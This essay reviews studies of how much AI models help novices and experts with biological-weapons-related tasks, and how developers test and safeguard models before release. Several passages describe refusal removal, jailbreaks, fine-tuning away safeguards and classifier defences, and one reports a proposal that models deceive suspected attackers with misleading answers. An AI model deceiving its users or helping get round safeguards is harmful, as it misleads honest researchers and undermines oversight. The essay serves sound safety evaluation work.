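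Measured uplift also depends on what the control group may use. Search engines now include AI summaries, so a control group without AI has to avoid part of the ordinary internet. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools people had in 2023. This comparison shows what AI adds in total, but not what a new model adds to existing models.

The plans are difficult to score because nobody can carry them out. Experts mark them instead, preferably without knowing which group wrote each one, so a score is an expert's judgement of a written plan.

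Refusals are the biggest obstacle to separating capability from control. Suppose people with only the internet have a 0.3 chance of getting a task right. One model has a capability of 0.8 but refuses so often that users' control is only 0.2, so its performance, the product of the two, is 0.16. A second model answers everything, which raises control to 0.8, but its capability is only 0.2, so its performance is also 0.16. A study of either model would find no uplift over the internet. But if somebody removes the first model's refusals and control rises to 0.8, its performance becomes 0.64 and its uplift 0.34, while the second model still provides no uplift.

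A study can tell these cases apart by adding a group whose model doesn't refuse, or by also testing the model without a human user. A test of the public version shows what an ordinary customer might get today, but not what somebody would get after breaking the safeguards.

### Two studies from 2024

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, RAND researchers Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested two unnamed chatbots from the summer of 2023. They formed 15 teams of three and asked each to play a group such as a doomsday cult. The teams had seven weeks to write an attack plan, with at most 80 hours of work per person. In the main comparison, four teams had only the internet and eight also had one of the chatbots, with its usual refusals in place.

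Four biologists and four security experts scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. The overall score was the geometric mean (the square root of the two scores' product), so a plan with a 9 and a 1 gets 3 instead of the 5 an ordinary average would give. This makes sense because an attack fails if either half of the plan fails.

Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64), and none of the plans was good enough to work. But the study had only 12 teams, so it could have missed a fair amount of help from the chatbots. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a loss of roughly 1.2 points to a gain of roughly 0.8.

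Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond what the models could do. Judging by their chat logs and interviews, this is only partly right, because the two chatbots disappointed users for different reasons. Chatbot A refused many detailed questions, and its teams went back to Google. Chatbot B was more forthcoming, although one team sometimes needed four or five attempts to get an answer. Its users then had to check its answers, and one team thought using it might have slowed them down. The result for A is therefore poor evidence about capability, since its refusals kept users from finding out what information it could provide. For B, weak capability is a more plausible explanation.

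During the study, the researchers added a team skilled at getting around safeguards. It earned the highest score, 5.24, but this does not show that refusals had held the other teams back. According to Mouton and colleagues, the team's skill with chatbots made no difference, and its good biology came mainly from careful reading of academic papers. Also, only four judges scored its plan, and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

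Two further teams with little knowledge of biology or language models scored 2.12 and 1.25 using a chatbot. The study had no similar team working without a chatbot, so it can't show whether beginners gained anything from using one.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study with 50 biology experts, who had PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone worked alone on five research tasks, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Graders who didn't know whether a participant had used GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10.

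| Average gain with GPT-4 (points out of 10) | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant, and GPT-4 didn't save either group any time. The experts gained more, perhaps because they knew what to ask and could recognise a good answer. However, OpenAI had given only the experts a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, so the study can't show whether their larger gain came from their expertise or from the lack of refusals. OpenAI could have separated the two effects by giving each version to half of the experts and half of the students who had a model.

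Walsh (2024) criticised the scoring in OpenAI's study. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so an almost entirely correct answer could score about the same as an entirely wrong one. The rule is realistic, because a real attempt would also fail at the missing step, but it hides partial progress and so makes a modest uplift harder to see.

Walsh reports that OpenAI's results would have been statistically significant without a correction for running multiple tests. Researchers who run 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 64% chance of at least one false positive if there is no real effect, so they often require stronger evidence from each test. This correction is normal practice, but it also makes researchers more likely to miss a real effect, which may be the worse mistake in a study meant to give early warning of a danger.

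Both studies tested models from 2023, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in another RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, that newer models do raise the risk and that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security. They didn't run another trial, so their paper doesn't overturn the 2024 findings about older models.

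### Anthropic's planning trials

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic tested whether the model helped novices plan how to acquire biological weapons. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the uplift was notable and contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards. The paper also notes that earlier uplift studies sometimes had only 8 to 10 participants and typically tested one model at a time, whereas a real attacker could compare several.

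In 2026 Anthropic tested people with much more training. The system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which PhD-level biologists had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Twelve used a version of Mythos Preview with its refusals removed, and six had only the internet. The graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

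| Who wrote the protocol | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group, but none was complete. Even the best had two critical failures. The model had no refusals, so refusals can't explain these flaws.

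Anthropic had said it would consider an average below 1.8 failures notable. If a protocol avoids each of the 18 critical failures independently and with equal probability, an average of 6.6 failures means about a 1 in 3,700 chance of avoiding them all. The chance rises to about 1 in 136 at an average of 4.3, and to about 1 in 7 at 1.8. Real failures aren't independent, so these odds are only illustrative, but they show how a model could seem to make steady progress for years while almost every plan fails, and then produce complete plans fairly often after one more improvement of the same size.

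The groups were small and conditions differed slightly. Opus 4.5 appears to have done better than its successor, but its users had four days instead of three in which to spend their 16 hours. Differences of about one failure between models may therefore mean very little.

The model working alone did about as well as the biologists using it. If its solo score is a fair measure of its capability, the biologists used nearly all of that capability, and the remaining failures were mostly due to the model's limits. However, the comparison rests on five runs, and a better scaffold might have revealed more capability.

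In another trial, ten PhD-level biologists used Mythos Preview to write a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological agent. No grader judged any plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. In several cases, the model elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it. These cases complicate the idea of control, because the model did exactly what the user asked but didn't serve the user's real goal of a workable plan. A user who doesn't know which ideas are bad can get less help from a model that follows instructions faithfully than from one that points out flaws.

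Later in 2026, Anthropic found the same weakness in Claude Mythos 5. The model often detected flaws that testers had planted in a request but carried out the request anyway. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and someone skilled with language models, reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of a plan, but all five plans had critical gaps.

### The main study of novices

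Zhang and colleagues ran the most informative study of what beginners can do with a model, using 57 participants who were new to complex biology experiments. Ten, mostly from fields such as English and film, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between having access to models and having only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, could program, and typically did one longer computer-based task, either with or without models. The eight task sets covered subjects such as virology, molecular biology and pathogen handling. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes to 13 hours.

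Participants with models could use several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once Anthropic released it, Claude Opus 4. The control group could search the web but had to avoid Google's AI summaries. Everyone recorded their best guess and confidence level every half hour.

The researchers report that models made novices 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Without models, novices were right about 5% of the time, or odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, which fits the reported figure of just over 17%. Accuracy therefore rose to about three and a half times its starting level. The confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy of between 12% and 27% with models. If the novices had started at 50%, the same odds ratio would have raised their accuracy to 81%, only 1.6 times the starting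 level.

This effect is large compared with those of 2024, and it appeared on seven of the eight task sets. Scores rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, and from 16.7% to 77.8% on one programming task. But on another programming task, which was more directly relevant to misuse, both groups scored zero.

The exception among the task sets was a long virology design exercise, on which the control group scored 58.2% and the group with models scored 53.4%, a difference that was not significant. The researchers had given every participant the scientific paper behind the exercise, and they think this removed much of the model's advantage because nobody had to find the right source. If so, part of the uplift elsewhere came from making information easier to find, which is also why the choice of control group matters.

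Zhang and colleagues also compared the novices with experts who had no AI. The novices with models did better on three of the four task sets that had expert scores, including virology troubleshooting (27.7% against 22.2%). But experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to an hour and a half on the same kind of question, so some of the novices' apparent advantage may come from the extra time.

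### Why novices did worse than the models alone

On most of the task sets where the researchers could compare them, the best model working alone outscored the novices who were using models.

| Task set | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology methods | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) |
| Practical biology research | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) |
| Work with human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
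| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model), 10.7% (average) |

On the molecular biology questions, a novice could in principle have scored about 49% by pasting each question into the best model and copying the answer. Novices often failed to get the model's answers or didn't use them, so the gap between their scores and the model's is a measure of control. In P = C × S, if we use the best model's own score as capability, the novices' control was about 0.51 on molecular biology and 0.70 on practical research. The PhD biologists with Mythos Preview avoided 13.7 of the 18 critical failures and the model alone avoided 14, so their control was about 0.98. The tasks and models were different, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if knowledge of a subject helps people steer a model.

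Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Most participants tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed doubt about which model to believe. Checking helps only if the person can recognise a mistake. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time and a novice working alone is right 5% of the time. If the novice overrules the model on a random 30% of questions, their score falls from 50% to 36.5%.

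Novices did not know in advance which model was best, so comparing them with the best model somewhat exaggerates their failure. The average model is a fairer standard, and novices matched it on the pathogen questions. They even beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that going back and forth with a model helps on more open questions. But a few participants had found the exact questions online, which could also explain the result. The researchers stopped collecting data on that test early because of this.

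Since the gap comes from users, it could shrink without any improvement in the models. If the novices had learned to trust the best model on molecular biology, their scores would have almost doubled. An uplift result can therefore become outdated if people get better at using AI or companies make it easier to use.

However, these tests probably make control look easier than it would be in a real plot. Each participant received a precise question that someone else had written. A person planning an attack has to work out which questions to ask, and no answer key exists to show whether copying the model's answer would be right.

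Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 supports this. The model's system card states that getting the best scientific work out of a model still takes scientific expertise, skill with language models and often several rounds of revision, and that "when user steering is suboptimal, capabilities rapidly diminished". In one exercise, six biologists, three specialists in the field and three generalists, each worked with someone skilled at using language models to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams.

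Graders estimated that the teams produced an average of 72.5 working days' worth of work in 16 hours. This suggests that skilled steering can replace some specialist knowledge, at least on paper. But if all six teams had been equally good, generalists would still have taken the top two places by chance one time in five, and no team worked without the model. The exercise therefore does not measure uplift, though it does give a reason to run a larger trial.

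### Safeguards and other limits of the study

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting past safeguards, and conclude that current safeguards hardly impede the misuse of biology. The figure is the share of cases in which an AI program reading participants' notes found no complaint about safeguards. The researchers asked participants to describe problems with the models in general, not refusals specifically, so someone who met a refusal and moved on might not have mentioned it.

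*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post, argues that most of the questions were too harmless to trigger safeguards. The objection is fair, though the post was drafted with AI help and reports no new data. The long virology exercise was probably the best test of refusals. When the researchers ran four models on it without a human, two refused most or all of the prompts. So the 89.6% figure doesn't show that safeguards fail on openly dangerous requests. It suggests that safeguards leave a good deal of useful biology unblocked, and that developers could block it only by also refusing many students and scientists.

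Zhang and colleagues suggest that misleading answers might deter attackers better than refusals, because users who are refused know to try elsewhere, while a plausible wrong answer wastes their time. They did not compare the two experimentally. A model that sometimes deceives its users would also be dangerous to honest researchers it mistook for attackers.

The novices had trouble telling good answers from bad. When participants with models were 100% confident in an answer, they were correct only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% in the control group. Someone who would otherwise have given up might carry on because a model has made them sure of a wrong answer. That could lead to a failed attack or an accident, and a test that counts correct answers would not record either as uplift.

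The study also has more ordinary weaknesses. Only ten people answered the written and multiple-choice questions, so a few unusually good or bad users could have affected the results considerably, although comparing each person with themselves reduces this problem. Nobody can give the control group a placebo model, so participants knew which condition they were in. Those who expected to do badly without AI may have tried less hard in that condition, and most people on the written tasks earned an hourly wage regardless of their score.

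The uplift is still unlikely to have been zero, because the differences were large and appeared on several kinds of task. But an accuracy of 17% is low, especially for anyone who needs many correct answers in a row. Correct answers also don't give anyone the skill to carry out the work by hand, which the Active Site trial later tested in a laboratory.

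## 2025–2026: Uplift trials in the laboratory

Growing cells in a laboratory requires keeping them free of contamination for weeks and noticing by eye when they look unhealthy. A written test can't measure these skills, so two research teams gave novices low-risk biological work in laboratories and compared those who had a language model with those who had only the internet.

### The Los Alamos pilot

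Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and asked them to get bacteria to produce a particular protein, which takes about three days. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet, and five had only the internet. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that three of the five with the model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the other five.

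If the model had made no difference, its users would still have done at least this much better by chance about one time in four. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which makes the model's effect harder to isolate. After a second attempt, four people with the model had succeeded, compared with either two or three without it (the paper's figures conflict). These results are consistent with a large benefit, a small one or none.

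The researchers learned more from watching people use the models. They had first tried a version of ChatGPT that also handled speech and video. Volunteers found it distracting and mostly went back to text. It also often gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to fix this, but its answers were so long and detailed that they slowed people down. The red button was an error in the model's knowledge, while the long answers were closer to a control problem because users had to find the useful part themselves.

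The Los Alamos team concluded that such studies would probably be too small to produce statistically significant results and should focus on how a model helps. But Active Site, a research non-profit, ran a trial that it expected to be large enough.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so they were not new to science. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million.

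The participants' five tasks were to measure out tiny volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive through several generations (cell culture), join pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), produce a low-risk virus, and measure the amount of RNA in a sample. Hong and colleagues call the middle three the core sequence because they model the essential steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence.

The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and the inventory included materials that the tasks didn't require. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

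People in the model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including models released during the trial, such as GPT-5. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous requests, so classifiers can't explain a weak result. All participants took a four-hour course in using language models before they knew which group they were in.

Active Site gives these success rates:

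| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row shows the main outcome, which the researchers had chosen in advance. Four people in the model group achieved it, compared with five in the other group. The P value was 0.759, meaning that if the models had no effect, the model group would do at least this well by chance about 76% of the time.

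Because so few people finished, this result rules out little. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would finish without models and 40.4% with them. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

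Success also seems to have depended a lot on the person. Participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture. If success at virus production had been unrelated to success at cloning, about two people in each group would have finished the core sequence, but four did in one group and five in the other. The same able people probably succeeded at both. A test of non-verbal reasoning predicted success at cell culture, but differences in the participants' limited biology experience did not.

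After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI assistance multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would complete a task unaided, about 28% would complete it with a model, with an interval from 15% to 52%. The estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. This analysis deserves less weight than one planned in advance, but it uses far more of the data than a count of the nine people who succeeded.

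People with models also got further. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group than of the control group completed each step except the final one in cloning. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people advance. The results for the steps are not independent, however, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. In cell culture, the model group succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts.

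### What forecasters had expected

Before the trial's results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) how many novices would finish the core sequence. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median answers. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

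| | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many people with models would finish. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, but not with the forecast of 27%. The forecasters were less clearly wrong about how much models multiply a novice's chances, because their ratio of 2.3 lies within the trial's confidence interval. The virologists were furthest off on the success rates, yet their ratio of 1.3 matches the researchers' combined estimate of 1.32 for the core sequence. Part of the surprise was therefore about novices rather than AI, because novices found the work much harder than the virologists had imagined.

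The results changed the forecasters' views only slightly. Parry and colleagues had asked them for the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it.

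If a repeat of the trial found a success rate of 25% with models and 5% without, the forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%. They expected only 7% of people with models to finish in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

### Whether the novices got the best out of the models

In an account published by METR, one of the trial's leaders points out that such a trial measures the combined effect of a model's best ability and the participants' skill in using it. In P = C × S, the trial measures P and can't show by itself which factor was weak.

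The novices seem to have had trouble using the models. Some hardly used them, while the heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks. Forty percent never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask whether cells look healthy. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to models became less confident that the models were useful, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the lost confidence to the models' limitations rather than the difficulty of the work.

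However, people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture, the only core task with enough successes to check. Each increase of one standard deviation in use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, but the confidence interval runs from 0.71 to 2.73, a range from some harm to a sizable benefit. People who are struggling may also ask more questions, which would hide a benefit. Use was measured by counting tokens, which does not show how well people used a model. The finding is evidence against the idea that the novices only needed to use the models more, but they might still have gained from using them better.

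The models' usefulness varied between tasks. Participants got step-by-step instructions for cell culture from the models, but for cloning the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The model group first requested materials sooner than the other group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

With models, the success rate was 3 percentage points lower in cloning and 14 points higher in cell culture. The researchers had assumed that models would raise it by 27 points in cloning and 5 points in cell culture.

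### Where the cloning task went wrong

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, looked more closely at the cloning task. Before starting lab work on this task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable method for joining them. People can make both choices at a computer, so a language model ought to be particularly useful here.

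The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having requested the right ones. But many of them had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, so Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' notebooks to find out what each person had used in their last attempt.

| Stage reached in the model group | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
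| Entered the trial | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right components | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

Of the 65 people who failed, 17 never requested materials, 31 used the wrong components or method, and 17 chose both correctly but still did not succeed. Nearly half therefore failed at choosing components or a method, which required no manual skill. By the original count, only 12 of 56 people (21%) succeeded at the hands-on stage, which made manual skill look like a much bigger obstacle.

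The 41% figure is not an estimate of what would have happened if everyone had received good advice. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful or more able, and some of the others would have failed at the laboratory work anyway, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. The sample of 29 people also leaves a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 26% to 59%.

We can still estimate how much the advice might have mattered by supposing that the 31 people who chose wrongly had chosen correctly. If 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the model group (32%) would have completed the task. At half that rate, the total would have been about 18 (24%), and if none had succeeded, it would have stayed at 12 (16%). The internet-only group's rate was 18%, so correct advice could have turned a slight disadvantage into a substantial gain, or made no difference.

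It is harder to say whether the wrong choices reflect weak capability or weak control. A model might fail to identify the right pieces even when given all the sequences, or the user might never have supplied the sequences. Rodriguez and colleagues had expected models to answer correctly if users gave them enough context. They found that mid-2025 models made consequential mistakes and also handled poor prompts badly, so both factors probably contributed.

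They report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope much better with poor prompts. The second improvement matters a great deal for novices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model answers a question correctly 80% of the time when an expert asks it and 30% of the time when a novice does, and that a newer model manages 90% and 75%. The expert gains 10 points and the novice gains 45. If we take the expert's rate as the model's capability, it rises only from 0.8 to 0.9, while the novice's control (the novice's rate divided by the expert's) rises from about 0.38 to 0.83. Control rises without the novice learning anything because the newer model is better at figuring out what a badly worded question means.

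Standard tests could easily miss such a change because, as Hong and colleagues note, many biology benchmarks use questions written by experts in technical language. In the example, such a benchmark would record the expert's 10 points and not the novice's 45.

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that future trials with newer models could find more uplift. This is reasonable, but a model that avoids known mistakes in one task may still be unable to design a whole project correctly. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whole-project design. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall, and only 27.0% of its attempts at developing a protocol passed.

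Many of the failures on this benchmark were near misses that an experienced molecular biologist would catch with a routine check, and they rarely came from a lack of basic knowledge. When the model had ten attempts at each of 50 protocols, it produced at least one correct version of 36 of them (72%). An expert who could pick out the correct version would therefore get far more from the model than a novice who accepted the first answer.

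### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Some people saw the Active Site result as confirmation that complex laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and find difficult to put into words. Others thought that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. If the first group is right, more capable and more steerable models may add little risk, because users would still lack that skill. If the second is right, the protection could disappear with a few new releases.

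The Los Alamos researchers write that skill is often a bigger obstacle than knowledge for an untrained person, but they also wanted to find out whether a model could pass on some of that skill. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may be better than text for teaching sterile technique and how to judge cell health. This would help explain why participants with the most advanced models of the time still preferred YouTube.

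Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term "tacit knowledge" groups together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to recognise common failures would take weeks to months, learning to adapt a protocol to local conditions months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented years.

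Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational skills, which are common. American universities awarded an estimated 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students a year compete in iGEM, a biological engineering contest. In 2025, Brent and McKelvey had similarly argued that tacit knowledge breaks down into separate abilities, and that models might be able to give guidance on them in words.

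Most of those students had teachers, colleagues and a working laboratory, so the numbers show that the skills are common but not that people can easily acquire them alone. Jia and colleagues also mention amateurs who have built laboratories at home, but a few successes don't show how many others gave up.

The Active Site trial is better evidence because nobody taught the participants the techniques. Even so, 55% of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Hong and colleagues describe this as much higher than anticipated, although the simulations they used to plan the trial had assumed 53%. The simulations were much further off on the other two core tasks. They assumed that 58.5% of people without models would succeed at cloning and 42% at virus production, but the actual rates were 18% and 12%.

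The cell culture results favour Jia and colleagues. The cloning results do too, to some extent, since so many people in the model group failed before manual skill could matter. The virus production results fit the other side better. Of the people who had succeeded at cell culture, only about 26% with models and 21% without them went on to produce enough virus. But they had less time left by then, so a lack of manual skill is not the only possible explanation.

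Models may also be able to help with some tacit knowledge. The model group had its largest advantage in cell culture, one of the most hands-on tasks. A model can suggest why someone's cells died, even though it can't show them how to hold a pipette, and people who understand their mistakes may need less practice.

Both trials also left out work that a real attempt would require. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. The virus was simpler to make than influenza. But an attacker could spend more than eight weeks and ask other people for advice, which the trial's rules prevented.

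An attacker might also have some training. METR notes that the trial directly addressed only one threat, a novice doing laboratory work, and that studies with experts would be substantially harder to run. In the written exercises, novices using models often did worse than the models alone, while trained biologists using them did almost as well as the models alone. Someone with a year or two of laboratory experience could probably catch some of the errors that misled participants in Active Site's cloning task, but neither laboratory trial included such people.

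## 2025–2026: Release decisions that assume a well-steered model

When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, it watched what people did with each version before publishing the next. By 2025, leading developers instead assumed that some attacker would steer a model well, and they tried to do so themselves in pre-release tests by removing refusals, adding tools and sometimes training the model further on dangerous subjects. This puts control (S) close to 1 in P = C × S, so the test results mostly reflect capability (C).

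In its study of the open model gpt-oss, OpenAI wrote that developers of earlier open models had estimated harm from how often a model refused unsafe requests, but that this describes only the published version, which attackers can change. One of OpenAI's tests asks written questions about the stages of making a biological threat, on which experts score about 20%. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. The model outscored the experts after OpenAI removed the refusals and trained it further on biology.

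Most people who might misuse an open model couldn't modify it like this, but they can download a copy that someone else has modified. The assumption is less realistic for a hosted model, because each user still has to get past the safeguards. A company that tests a hosted model without refusals mainly learns how strong its safeguards need to be.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risks, the company could release a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from certain capability thresholds. Otherwise it had to apply stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The relevant threshold was a significant ability to help people with a basic scientific or technical education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear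 weapons.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tests that included acquiring a virus. Some outside testers found that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic's planning trial with novices also indicated that Opus 4 was more capable. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 improved only modestly and did not come near the threshold for Level 3 protections.

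Under Anthropic's policy, doubt about whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold was enough to trigger stricter safeguards. The evidence did not prove that it had, and Anthropic did not claim so. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 with classifiers that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. Their main purpose was to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards on many different questions. Anthropic focused on these because making a biological weapon would take a long series of answers, which a jailbreak that works only once can't provide.

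Anthropic also found that some jailbreaks make the model's answers much worse. In the earlier illustration, if a jailbreak raises control to 0.9 but cuts capability from 0.8 to 0.2, performance reaches only 0.18, less than the 0.3 the same user could manage without the model. A count of successful jailbreaks can therefore overstate how much they help an attacker.

The classifiers would be useless if someone stole the weights and ran the model elsewhere. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If a model's weights took up a terabyte, for example, copying them out at one megabyte per second would take more than 11 days, giving the company time to notice the theft.

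Anthropic also released the next version, Opus 4.1, under ASL-3 as a precaution, according to its *Claude 4.1 System Card*. In 2023 the company had promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* noted that the company's May 2025 policy did not publicly define ASL-4. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 version of the policy.

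A standard that depends on ruling out danger also becomes less useful as models improve. Anthropic acknowledged that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold, so "not yet ruled out" could become the usual result for new models. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the new version relies less on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk.

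### gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. Because the company could not add a classifier or withdraw the model later, it had to estimate beforehand what attackers might turn the model into. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI set out to determine whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, High capability means giving novices meaningful help they would not otherwise have had in creating known threats.

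OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they trained one copy of gpt-oss to research biology with a web browser and another on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

The biology model improved substantially, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. It still scored lower than OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and led by one point on that one. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four tests by SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than the open model DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

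The cybersecurity model barely improved; its gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and o3 did better. In five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High capability in both fields. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified gpt-oss was also below High, and OpenAI released gpt-oss.

The two fields differed partly because there was less control to gain in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and the browser helped little with them. The model often made more general mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools or giving up on a promising approach. A better scaffold can sometimes fix such mistakes, as it did in Singer and colleagues' experiment. OpenAI used only simple scaffolds, so the 0% score is weak evidence about what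 a well-equipped attacker could have achieved.

The worst case one team finds is a lower bound on the true worst case. If 50 outside teams each had an independent 5% chance of finding a much better method than OpenAI did, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Outside teams can also keep trying for years, with better tools. OpenAI acknowledged that its training sets were small, that its cybersecurity examples included no previously unknown real-world flaws, and that it had not tried putting back the biology documents it had filtered out of the original training data.

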